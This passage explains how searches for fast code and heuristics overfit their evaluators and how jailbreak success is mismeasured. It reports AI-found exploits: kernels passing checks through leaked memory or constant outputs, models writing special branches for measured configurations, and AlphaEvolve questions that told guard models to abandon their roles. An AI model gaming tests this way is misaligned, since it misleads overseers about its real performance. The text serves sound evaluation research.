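1. Write down where the heuristic will be used, including the range of sizes and any fixed quantities such as the bin capacity. If real instances exist, set some aside before the search starts. For a company that packs parcels, last month's parcels are a better test than any formula for item sizes.

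2. Test on new instances from the generator that the search used. This isolates the effect of having too few instances. Convert the smallest useful gain into whole bins or kilometres, and add instances until luck is unlikely to produce it. Herrmann and Pallez used 1,000 sequences for most of their comparisons. Run the baseline on the old and the new instances as well, to see whether one set is simply harder.

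3. Vary the size in both directions. *PathWise* (2026), a paper on another search method, tests its heuristics on larger and more numerous instances than earlier papers did, which is a sensible habit. But FunSearch's bin-packing rules improve with length and fail on short sequences, so a test with only larger instances would have missed their main weakness. Include sizes between those in the selection set too. They would have exposed the tiling program, and they can also expose code with special branches for the tested configurations.

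4. Change the distribution one feature at a time. For bin packing, add small items, change the capacity, and shuffle the order. For routes, try both clustered and scattered cities. Then multiply every size or distance by ten, which shouldn't change any decision.

5. Use public collections such as TSPLIB or the bin-packing library BPPLIB, and report each dataset separately. A single average would hide the fact that an evolved rule was the best of ten on one dataset in Sim and colleagues' study.

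6. Compare with classical rules on every set. For bin packing, these should include first fit, best fit and a simple rule with a few thresholds, tuned on the same instances as the evolved one. For routes, also consider an ordinary solver. Zhu and colleagues took their reference tours on random maps from a solver called LKH-3, so a gap of 12.8% means that an existing program already finds much shorter tours.

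7. Search for instances on which the new heuristic loses. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a way to do this with a language model, which repeatedly modifies instances and keeps those with the largest ratio between two heuristics' costs. With best fit as the second heuristic, such a search might have turned up sequences of small items for FunSearch's first rule. The resulting instances show what kind of input to avoid, but they are too unusual to include in an average score.

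## Optimizing code for speed without tuning it to the test

A search for faster code starts from a program that already gives correct answers. The new version has to give the same answers in less time, so the evaluator must check correctness and measure running time. A candidate can do well on both and still be slow or wrong on inputs that the evaluator doesn't test.

### How a search scores a kernel

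Most of the evidence comes from GPU *kernels*, small programs that a graphics processor runs in thousands of parallel copies. In a kernel that adds two long lists of numbers, for example, each copy adds one pair. Neural networks spend most of their running time in kernels, and few engineers can write fast ones. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, includes kernels for common operations.

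The usual benchmark is KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch programs with fixed input sizes. It has 100 single operations, 100 short combinations of operations and 50 whole networks. The proposer writes a kernel to replace the PyTorch program, and the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Compile the kernel.
2. Run it and the PyTorch program on the same inputs, and check that the outputs agree within a tolerance.
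3. Time both over repeated runs, after some untimed runs to warm up the processor.
4. Divide PyTorch's time by the kernel's. The result is the *speedup*, so 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast.

A search then turns the results into a single score. Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (2026), in *KernelFoundry*, give 0 to a kernel that doesn't compile and 0.1 to one that compiles but fails the check. A correct kernel gets

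0.5 + 0.5 · min(1, speedup / target)

with a default target of 2. A speedup of 1.5 therefore scores 0.875. The cap has a useful side effect, because a fake speedup of 100 scores no higher than an honest speedup of 2. The price is that the score can't tell an honest 2 from an honest 5.

Many published results have no such cap. *CudaForge* (2025) states that when a method writes several candidate kernels, it reports the fastest correct one for each task. "Correct" here means only that the kernel passed the check. If any candidate passes without doing the computation, it will probably be the fastest, since it takes almost no time to run.

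### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 Sakana AI, the company that later released ShinkaEvolve, published *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025). Its search produced 30,615 kernels for KernelBench, about 120 per task, and 17,481 of them passed the correctness check. The best kernels had a median speedup of 1.34x over PyTorch across all 250 tasks. The project page also listed speedups of up to 381x for instance normalization, a rescaling step in neural networks, and up to 147x for multiplying lower triangular matrices.

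A Twitter user, @main_horse, tested the published kernels and helped expose a flaw in the evaluator. Lange, Prasad and colleagues explain in a note in their report that the search had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

Sakana AI had already discarded some early results because kernels reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the news site Hackster. This could happen, for example, if the evaluator copies PyTorch's output from a block of GPU memory and frees the block without erasing it. The kernel may then get the same block when it requests one of the same size. If it writes nothing there, the evaluator reads PyTorch's answer as the kernel's output, and the kernel passes the check at any tolerance and on any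 input.

According to the note in the report, the exploit occurred in "a small percentage of cases". By 24 February Sakana AI had issued a broader statement, quoted in the Hackster article, that the system "could also find other novel exploits in the benchmark's tasks". The company apologized, said it had closed many of the loopholes and promised to revise the paper and its results.

A few fake kernels hardly change a median over 250 tasks, but they can take the top places in a ranking by speedup. The largest numbers in such an announcement are therefore the least reliable. In the report's own comparison of search settings, the best kernel for lower triangular matrices had a speedup of only 4.4, far below the 147 on the project page. The two figures come from different runs, but a gap that large is a reason to check the faster kernel closely.

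Lange, Prasad and colleagues had checked their top kernels on a range of inputs, but such checks aren't enough when the evaluator leaks the answer. Later users of the kernels have been more careful. For a comparison on 59 tasks, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) takes the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each task from Sakana AI's archive and reviews its code. If the review finds gaming, or a kernel that merely calls PyTorch, the next-fastest kernel replaces it.

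### A stricter benchmark

In September 2025 the company published its revised work as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Most of the problems it describes are in KernelBench's tasks, so they would remain even if the evaluation code had no bugs.

One task multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. The PyTorch program treats the diagonal matrix as a full matrix, even though almost all its entries are zero. A kernel that multiplies each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry is 51 times as fast. The kernel is correct, but a better line of PyTorch would remove most of the speedup.

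Another task runs a three-dimensional convolution, averages the result down to one channel, and applies softmax across that channel. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so for a single number it always returns 1, and the convolution has no effect on the output. The search produced a kernel that simply outputs the constant 1, for a speedup of 124 times. This kernel is correct for every input, but the speedup doesn't come from computing convolutions faster.

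In other tasks, the correct outputs are all close to zero. Softmax over thousands of numbers is one example, because each number's share of the total is tiny. If every correct output lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes another search system, tightens KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001. It also increases warm-up runs from 1 to 32 and timed runs from 10 to 128.

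Lange, Sun and colleagues removed every task whose outputs were too small, too uniform or too insensitive to the input, and had a language model flag inefficient PyTorch programs. They excluded nearly 90 of the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels. Their search achieved an average speedup of 3.13x on all 200 tasks and 1.49x on those that remained after the exclusions.

So more than two-thirds of the apparent gain over PyTorch came from tasks they considered flawed. The exact share depends on the language model's judgement, because most of the excluded tasks failed only the test for inefficient programs. Some speedups on those tasks may be as real as the one for diagonal matrices.

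The replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input sizes and sets of starting values, and measures time in more than one way. It also covers the backward pass, the part of training that computes how to adjust a network. Speedups on its forward-pass tasks reached about 2.5x.

The new correctness checks cover several settings, but the search still timed kernels on only one. When Lange, Sun and colleagues timed the winners on other input sizes, two simple kernels, for layer normalization and a small network layer, lost some of their advantage, while a more complex block from an image-recognition network kept it. A kernel can thus be correct in every setting and still be overfit to the input size on which the search timed it.

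### Twenty-two tasks with a hidden configuration

Gallego measured how often this happens, using kernels written in Metal, Apple's counterpart to CUDA. Ten tasks come from scientific computing, such as simulating particles or waves, and twelve from cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 proposed the code, with one search for nearly every combination of model and task.

Each task has three *measured* configurations, which form the selection set, and one *hidden* configuration. For example, the measured configurations might be grids of different sizes, and the hidden one might use another grid size, a different prime number or different data.

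The loop keeps one incumbent kernel and usually runs for 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the proposer receives the incumbent, its own last attempt, and both kernels' results on every measured configuration, then writes one new kernel. The new kernel replaces the incumbent only if it scores higher. After the last round, the evaluator runs the final incumbent and the starting kernel on the hidden configuration.

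*Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) scores a kernel on the scientific tasks by the fraction it reaches of the highest speed that the chip's memory and arithmetic units allow, not by comparing it with PyTorch. The evaluator takes the geometric mean of this fraction over the three measured configurations and gives zero if any output is wrong.

A search counts as a win if the final kernel is at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the measured configurations. The win *transfers* if the kernel is correct and also at least 5% faster on the hidden one. Of 53 wins, 37 transferred and 16 did not:

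| Reason for failure | Wins | Example | Measured speedup | Hidden speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong results on an unmeasured branch | 2 | Lookup proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | wrong output |
| Strategy fitted to the measured data | 3 | Bucket sums, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| No room for improvement | 2 | Number transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40 | 1.01 |

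**Fingerprinting.** The sumcheck task is one step of a cryptographic proof, in which the kernel multiplies d tables of numbers together. Every measured configuration had d = 2. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a separate branch for that value, which it called "the benchmark case" in its message. The branch needs only three multiplications per pair of table entries. All other values of d go through a general loop. No measurement reached that loop, so tuning it could not improve the measured speed. The hidden configuration had d = 3, and on it the winning kernel was 10% slower than the starting kernel.

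GPT-5.5 did something similar with the three-dimensional Fourier transform. Its kernel picks a routine by size. For sizes it has no routine for, it falls back on a method that takes about N² steps, while a fast Fourier transform takes about N log₂ N. At the hidden size of N = 256, the fallback takes about 65,536 steps instead of 2,048. The kernel was 2.95 times as fast as the starting kernel on the measured sizes but 0.23 times as fast on the hidden one.

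A kernel can also depend on the configuration without containing a branch for it. One cryptographic task uses carry-less multiplication, which is binary multiplication that ignores carries. Opus 4.7 sped up the multiplication routine by giving every parallel copy of the program its own 16-entry table. In the measured configurations, the compiler inserts this routine three times per copy, and the kernel runs at 2.10 times the starting speed. The hidden configuration works with larger numbers and needs the routine 15 times. The tables then no longer fit in the processor's fastest storage, so data spills into slower memory and the kernel runs at 0.34 times the starting speed.

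Looking for suspicious if-statements would not reveal this problem. Gemini's kernel for the same task used a method that needs less storage, and its speedup rose from 3.44 on the measured configurations to 4.13 on the hidden one.

The lookup proof can use either of two prime numbers, and the kernel repeatedly needs the remainder after dividing by the chosen prime. Division is slow, so programmers multiply by a precomputed constant instead. Gemini's constant for one of the primes, which the measured configurations never used, was about 9 billion and off by 5. This made the outputs wrong for that prime, but the verifier never ran that code during the search. GPT-5.5 had the right constant on the same task, with speedups of 46.0 and 27.2.

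The other case is a statistical simulation in which Opus 4.7 wrote separate code for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. Its program used the 32-dimension code for all remaining sizes, so it produced wrong samples on the hidden configuration, which had 24 dimensions. Gemini also wrote specialized versions for different dimensions, but its kernel was correct at 24 dimensions and 17.6 times as fast as the starting kernel.

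**Fitted strategies.** In the bucket task, the kernel sorts points into buckets according to random numbers and adds up each bucket. Gemini's kernel assigned one parallel worker to each bucket, which works well when the buckets are about the same size, as they were in the measured data. The hidden data followed a Zipf distribution, in which a few values are extremely common, and one bucket received about 38% of the points. Its worker had to process them one after another while the others waited, and the speedup fell from 6.87 to 1.02.

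Opus 4.7's kernel for this task also relied on the points being evenly spread. It reserved space for the number of points expected under that assumption and switched to a slow method when the space ran out. Its speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18, which still counts as a transfer.

An average over configurations can hide the problem even in the measured results. On a simulation of magnetism, Opus 4.7's winning kernel was about 4% slower than the starting kernel on the two larger measured grids. It still won because its geometric mean speedup across the measured grids was 1.13, which implies a speedup of nearly 1.6 on the smallest grid. The kernel was 6% slower than the starting kernel on the hidden grid, which was between the two larger grids in size.

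In two benign cases, the starting kernel left almost no room for improvement at the hidden size. Gemini's transform really was better on small inputs, where arithmetic takes most of the time. At the hidden size, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic, and the starting kernel was already moving it about as fast as the memory allowed. In the other case, a wave simulation, both the starting kernel and the winner reached 97% of the hardware limit on the hidden grid.

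### When the task description names the hidden configuration

Three of the twelve cryptographic task descriptions revealed the hidden configuration by mistake. For example, the description of one transform listed 3329 and 8380417 as the possible values of the modulus (the number the kernel divides by to get remainders). Every measured configuration used 3329, and the hidden one used 8380417. GPT-5.5 wrote a separate routine for each modulus, with speedups of 3.92 on the measured configurations and 4.08 on the hidden one.

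In four searches, the winning program contained a special branch for the hidden configuration that the description had revealed. All four count among the 37 successful transfers, although the hidden test no longer included anything unexpected.

Gallego then ran two new sets of searches on the three tasks with all three models. One set used the original descriptions. For the other, Gallego removed the hidden configuration from everything the model saw and left the evaluator unchanged.

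Four of the nine winners had a branch for the hidden configuration with the original descriptions, and all four branches disappeared with the redacted ones. One new branch appeared because GPT-5.5 wrote code for several standard lengths of a cryptographic hash, which happened to include the hidden length. It had tuned the code for every length, so the kernel also did well on the hidden one. Removing a value from the description therefore doesn't hide it if the model can guess it from public standards.

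The effect on speed is much less clear. On two of the tasks, every winner was 10 to 21 times as fast as the starting kernel on the hidden configuration, with or without the leak. The third task, the transform with two moduli, gave these hidden speedups:

| Proposer | Original description | Redacted description |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | wrong output | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

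Gallego concludes from GPT-5.5's result that the leak had hidden a failure to generalize. That may be true of this kernel, since the redacted winner was tuned to 3329 alone. But the other two models did better after the redaction, and each cell is a single search, so the differences could be variation between searches. Overall, seven of nine winners transferred with the original descriptions and eight of nine with the redacted ones. The experiment is good evidence that models use a leaked configuration, but it only weakly supports any estimate of how much the leak raises hidden scores.

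### What the 30% figure means

Sixteen of the 53 wins failed (30%), with a standard 95% interval of about 20% to 44%. The real uncertainty is larger because the three models worked on the same tasks.

The figure also combines different kinds of cases. Without the two benign cases, it falls to 26%. If the four wins that benefited from a leak also count as failures, it rises to 34%, although some of those kernels would probably have transferred anyway. In 17% of wins, explicit or implicit fingerprinting made the kernel slow.

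The threshold for success is lenient. On the lookup proof, Opus 4.7's speedup fell from 44.0 to 4.80 and still counts as a transfer. Each task also has only one hidden configuration, so a kernel that passed may be slow or wrong on many others. But several hidden configurations are very different from the measured ones. In the sumcheck task, both d and the prime changed, which is a harder test than a slightly larger input. Different hidden configurations could easily have produced a rate of 15% or 50%.

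Measurement noise is probably a minor problem. Gallego timed each configuration 30 times, in three groups of ten, and used medians. He also measured four starting kernels repeatedly. The score varied between runs by less than 1% for three of them and by about 10% for the fourth, a transform that takes less than a millisecond. Hidden speedups just below 1, such as 0.97, are still hard to distinguish from no change.

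Variation between searches matters more. Gallego repeated three searches with Opus 4.7. One that had transferred successfully gave almost the same result. The new sumcheck winner had no branch for d = 2, but its arithmetic was tuned for only one of the two primes, and its hidden speedup was again about 0.89. In the carry-less multiplication task, all ten new kernels were slower than the starting one, so there was no speedup to test.

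The division into causes is also somewhat uncertain. A language model graded the failures and had to cite specific code or measurements for each one, and the author reviewed the grades. A second model, which didn't see those grades, agreed with them on 15 of 21 cases, and on 18 when the only choice was between gamed and benign.

The task descriptions asked for general kernels and nobody told the models to cheat, so the study shows that an ordinary search can produce overfitted code unprompted. Opus 4.7 also described its d = 2 branch openly. The study didn't compare these kernels with kernels written without scores, so it doesn't show that selection alone is responsible, which is what Gallego suggests. Programmers often write special cases for common inputs, and a model that has learned from their code may do the same in its first draft.

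Gallego's bound on inflation gives no useful guarantee when a search measures three configurations and receives detailed feedback, so a hidden test was the only protection these searches had. The 70% of wins that transferred are a real achievement, and they include kernels that kept speedups of 4x to 27x when the hidden configuration used a different prime.

### When specialization is legitimate

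Fast code is usually specialized. Lange, Prasad and colleagues give the example of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for language models. Version 2 reaches 35% of the theoretical top speed of Nvidia's H100 processor, while version 3, written specifically for that generation of processors, reaches 75%. Wiedemann and colleagues include this kind of tuning in their search. The proposer can write a kernel with adjustable settings, such as the size of the blocks it divides the data into, and the system looks for the values that suit the user's inputs and hardware.

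Tuning a kernel to particular input sizes is fine if the user knows which sizes it is fast on. A company that always runs one network with the same input sizes has no reason to care about others. A kernel can also be tuned for several cases. For a cryptographic hash whose description listed widths of 2, 3 and 4, Opus 4.7 wrote and tuned a branch for each width, including the one that the search never measured. The hidden speedup was small, at 1.06.

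By contrast, a kernel that gives wrong output at 24 dimensions violates a specification that covers that size, however fast the kernel is at 8, 16 and 32. It would be acceptable if the specification covered only those three sizes and the kernel rejected all others.

A slow fallback is harder to judge. Gallego's task descriptions require kernels that handle every parameter value at run time, and the sumcheck description forbids building those values into the compiled code. The winning kernel literally complies with this rule, since it reads d at run time and then branches on it. It returns correct results for d = 3, but it defeats the purpose of the rule.

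Whether such a kernel is worth using depends on the workload. Let q be the share of the starting kernel's running time that goes to cases like the hidden one. For the sumcheck kernel, the new running time as a fraction of the old is

(1 − q)/8.14 + q/0.90

This is below 1 as long as q is less than about 89%. So for most users the fingerprinted kernel would still be a large improvement, even though the claim that it is 8 times as fast would be false for some inputs. The same calculation gives limits of about 21% for the carry-less multiplication and 16% for the Fourier transform, so switching would slow down the code of someone who spends a fifth of the time on large transforms.

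The program can avoid that loss simply by using the new kernel only for tested configurations and the old kernel for the rest. This makes the new kernel's limits explicit, but it requires maintaining two versions. The approach works less well for the bucket task, because the program would first have to check whether the points are evenly spread, which also takes time.

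## Searching against a language-model judge

Code can time a kernel or check a packing for overlaps, but some evaluators need a language model to answer questions or judge text. Georgiev and colleagues built two of these for AlphaEvolve as side experiments, using very cheap models. In both, the search found wording that exploited the models' weaknesses.

### The oracle and the guards

In one experiment, AlphaEvolve evolved programs to identify hidden mathematical functions. A program earned 1,000 points for each correct guess. It could give up 1 point to learn the function's value at a chosen input, or 10 points to question an "oracle", a language model that knew the function. The game ended after five wrong guesses. Testing one program involved about a hundred functions and hundreds of model calls.

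Georgiev and colleagues instructed the oracle to answer simple questions and never reveal the whole function. Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later programs worded their questions so that the oracle sometimes repeated the formula in its reply, and the programs that got it to do so fastest scored best. The researchers then restricted the oracle to "yes" and "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This worked better, but the oracle often answered difficult questions wrongly. The final programs beat those without access to language models but were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

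The other experiment used a logic puzzle. Three doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. Of three guards, one always tells the truth, one always lies, and one is truthful only about the prize behind Door A. The program isn't told which guard is which and may ask two yes/no questions before opening a door. The evaluator ran each program on all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes, with cheap language models playing the guards, and averaged the winnings. Opening a door at random wins $70 on average.

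AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. The strategy averaged only $83 because the cheap models often answered its convoluted questions incorrectly. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The search then moved on to questions that interfered with the guards' instructions, and the average rose in steps to $110. The final version told the guards to abandon their roles and answer truthfully.

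The score was therefore misleading in both directions. A correct solution scored only $83, while a program that no longer solved the puzzle scored the full $110. If the guards had kept to their roles, that last program would just have asked a direct question of someone who might be lying.

A language-model judge's mistakes are often systematic rather than random, so the same kind of text causes the same mistake each time. Running the judge again doesn't remove these mistakes, and the search tends to keep whatever wording causes them.

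Rewriting the judge's instructions may not help much either. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 models as judges of whether text was safe. The judges could learn from new information, but rarely changed their verdicts when the given context or definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as unsafe.

### Measuring attack success

Much of the evidence on how judges behave under search comes from automated jailbreak testing. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to help with a harmful request it should refuse. In a typical test, a program rewrites the request, the target model answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is harmful. These steps repeat until the judge labels an answer harmful or the budget runs out.

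The *attack success rate* is the share of requests for which the judge labels at least one answer a success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the name is misleading because the rate counts requests, not individual attacks.

A judge can make two kinds of error. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels successful, and its *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of successful attacks that it labels failures. Suppose the target answers each request once, and a share a of the attacks truly succeed. The judge detects a fraction 1 − FNR of these and wrongly adds a fraction FPR of the rest, so

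measured rate = (1 − FNR) · a + FPR · (1 − a)

If a judge has a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 10%, and 1% of attacks truly succeed, the measured success rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. If 50% succeed, the measured rate is 46%, which is too low. False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they should be for a well-protected model.

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal the size or direction of its bias. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable models, each with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% for the first model and 46% for the second. This can happen if the judge has a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 10% on the first model's answers, and rates of 16% and 24% on the second's. The second model then looks safer only because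 the judge makes different mistakes on its answers.

### Fifty tries with a 2% error rate

An FPR of 2% sounds harmless, but a search gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If the errors are independent and every attempt truly fails, the probability of at least one false success in K tries is

1 − (1 − FPR)^K

If a judge has a false positive rate of 2% and each request gets 50 tries, the chance of at least one false positive per request is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. A model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on almost two-thirds of the requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that even a false positive rate of 1% gives a figure of 39.5%.

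A judge's real errors are not independent. If the judge misreads every answer to one request in the same way, the error appears on the first try and more tries don't make it more likely, so the formula overestimates the probability. But a loop that uses the judge's verdicts to rewrite its prompts can move towards the kind of answer the judge misreads, and the true probability may then be higher than the formula gives.

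Real successes accumulate the same way. If each try has a 1% chance of truly succeeding, 392 tries will produce at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a published comparison in which one method scored 89% by taking the best of 392 answers per request, while another scored 31% with one answer per request.

They also tested how well repetition works alone. They gave Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, 160 requests with no jailbreak and sampled 50 answers to each at a high temperature. The judged success rate was 83%. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on this model. The judges weren't identical, and some of the 83% may be false positives, but a method that takes the best of 50 tries should be compared with 50 tries of the plain request.

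### What people find in the claimed successes

Early jailbreak studies often counted an answer as a success if it contained no phrases from a list of refusals. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for jailbreak testing, introduced a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers and compared it with earlier measures on human-labelled examples.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared automated jailbreak evaluators with human raters. They applied 17 jailbreaks to four models and had people rate 1,361 answers from 0 (not jailbroken) to 1 (fully jailbroken). On average, refusal-phrase matching scored answers 0.48 higher than the human raters did, the HarmBench classifier scored them 0.01 higher, and OpenAI's moderation filter scored them 0.16 lower.

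Souly and colleagues' own evaluator, StrongREJECT, has a language model judge whether an answer refuses the request and how specific and convincing it is. With every part on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A vague or incoherent answer therefore gets a low score even if it contains no refusal. On average, these scores were 0.01 too high.

Such empty answers are common because jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model with no safety training that answers harmful requests without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers less useful and to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. So a search that minimizes refusals may select prompts that make the target model less capable.

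Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem in 2026 when they tested eight attacks on three small models. An attack that translates requests into less common languages had the highest success rate, 96.0%, when measured by refusal-phrase matching, but the lowest, 2.7%, when Qwen3-30B judged the answers by StrongREJECT's criteria. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final answers for one model, and 31 only translated the request back into English.

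They also sent Llama 2 each of 50 plain requests 100 times. The success rate was 100% by phrase matching, 50% by the Qwen judge, and about 42% when the answers were read by hand. The manual figure is an informal estimate based on one author's judgement, but it suggests repeated asking produces some real failures.

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 answers. The table gives each judge's precision (the share of its claimed successes that people confirm) and recall (the share of truly harmful answers that it finds). The rates in the first column follow from Gao's figures:

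| Judge | Measured success rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45% | – | – |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 84% | 97% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 81% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 94% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 89% | 6% |

The last three are small general-purpose models, and Gao didn't tune their prompts, so with better ones they would probably detect more of the harm. The differences are still remarkable, since all four judges scored the same answers.

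More careful procedures do better. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators, five of which used the same language model, on two human-labelled sets of 400 and 330 answers. The best was JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It was 92.3% accurate on one set and 95.2% on the other, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. But even a false positive rate of 3.9% would give an 86% chance of at least one false success in 50 independent tries.

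Another evaluator, the JailbreakBench judge, was 85.5% accurate on the smaller set, but 35% of the attacks it marked as successful had failed. It also missed a quarter of the real successes. These errors partly cancelled out, so its measured success rate was about 26%, close to the true 22%. A judge can therefore give nearly the right success rate while being unreliable about which attacks worked.

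### Accuracy after selection

A search returns the answers that a judge has labelled successful, including its mistakes, rather than a random sample. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five kinds of attack on four models, used the StrongREJECT classifier to select answers that looked harmful, and collected 6,642 human labels for them. It then used four other judges to score a subset with equal numbers of truly harmful and harmless answers. The judges did little better than chance, and on some combinations of attack and model they did worse.

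This is consistent with the accuracies of around 90% in other tests. The classifier had already removed the plain refusals, which any judge can recognise, so the remaining answers were unusually hard. But accuracy on these hard cases is the relevant measure for checking whether a search's claimed successes are real.

Correcting for a judge's false positives can change how attacks rank. Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, had the highest success rate of the attacks in one comparison, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. They also followed several attacks step by step and found that people didn't consistently rate answers from later optimization steps as more harmful than earlier ones.

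### Harm that judges miss

Safety judges also miss harmful answers. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), four judges scored 100 answers, half of them harmful. The judges flagged 10 to 22% of the harmless answers as harmful and missed 2 to 50% of the harmful ones. Eiras and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the answers in other styles without changing their content. Human labels barely changed, but in one style the share of harmful answers that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12 to 36%. After changes meant to fool the judges, which left the harmful content in place, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, missed every harmful answer.

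A judge can be biased even when it looks reliable overall. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked its judge, GPT-4o-mini, against human labels for 200 answers. The judge agreed with the human labels on 93% of the answers, but it reported less harm than people did.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, examined the high-confidence errors of Jev, a commercial safety judge. Of 267 harmful answers, Jev confidently passed 30 as safe, but it never confidently flagged a harmless answer. An attack search that stopped whenever Jev was confident of harm would therefore produce few false successes but miss some real ones. A search for *safe* prompts would instead count the missed harmful answers as successes, which would raise its scores.

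Lee and colleagues tested the second situation by using the judge as the reward when training models to be safe. Unlike the searches described here, training changes the model's weights, but both favour whatever the judge scores highly. When the reward was the judge's estimated probability that an answer was safe, the amount of harm the judge confidently missed fell in all 11 runs, according to a separate judge. When the reward was pass or fail, the missed harm increased in both runs. So optimizing against a flawed judge doesn't always increase the harm it misses. A graded score may be safer than a pass/fail one, but two pass/fail runs on a single model are too few to be sure.

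### A second judge

The simplest check is to score the claimed successes again with a judge that the search never used. In the example with 50 tries, the first judge gives a false success for 64% of requests. If the second judge also has a false-positive rate of 2% and its errors are independent, it confirms 2% of these, which leaves false successes for 1.3% of all requests. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, 32% of requests still have a false success.

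Judges often make the same mistakes. Two other safety classifiers missed 15 and 16 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. If the errors were independent, Lee and colleagues would expect about 3 shared misses with one of them. In a separate set of 10 confident misses, none of the language-model judges, which included frontier models, caught more than one. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, panels of judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. A second judge can therefore expose false successes, but its agreement is weak evidence that a success is real.

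The second judge should at least be a different model from any used in the search. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, Qwen3-30B both wrote the prompts for a persuasion-based attack and judged the final answers. On one target, the success rate was 100% by its judgments and 18% by those of a separately trained classifier. Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so it isn't clear which figure is closer to the truth, but the 100% isn't independent of the model that wrote the prompts.

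Two judges can agree on most answers yet disagree about the few that matter. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), a second judge re-scored 400 answers and agreed with the first on 90% of them. But of the 62 answers that the first judge had labelled unsafe, the second judged 26 to be safe, and it judged 13 of the other 338 to be unsafe.

The benefit of the safety training also appeared smaller under the second judge. Under the first judge, 252 answers went from unsafe to safe. The second judge also rated 246 of the new answers safe, but in 100 of those cases it rated the original answer safe too, leaving only 146 that went from unsafe to safe.

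### Human labels and corrected rates

Human labels are the best way to settle such disagreements, and a random sample is usually enough. Suppose a search claims success on 80 of 200 requests (40%), and people read 50 of the claimed successes, picked at random, and confirm 30. The precision is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46 to 72%. Multiplying by the claimed rate gives a confirmed success rate of 24%, with an interval of roughly 18 to 29%. The sample has to be random because the most striking successes, which a paper might choose as examples, are probably more reliable than the rest.

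Gao recommends reporting this product of success rate and precision next to the raw rate. It corrects for false positives but not for harmful answers that the judge missed. For the HarmBench classifier in the table above, the correction gives 44%, close to the true 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it gives 8%, because that judge's main problem is low recall. Finding the missed successes requires checking a sample of the reported failures. In the example, the search reported failure on 120 requests. If people found harmful answers for 6% of them, the estimate would rise from 24% to about 28%.

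If people label a separate calibration set instead, the equation for the measured rate can be solved for a:

corrected rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both describe this estimator, which dates from 1978. Its confidence interval has to account for uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the measured rate.

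For example, suppose a judge flags 60 of 200 answers as harmful, or 30%. On a calibration set, it wrongly flags 10 of 100 harmless answers and misses 20 of 100 harmful ones. The corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 29%. The correction barely changes the estimate because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, but it widens the 95% interval from 24–36% to about 17–40%.

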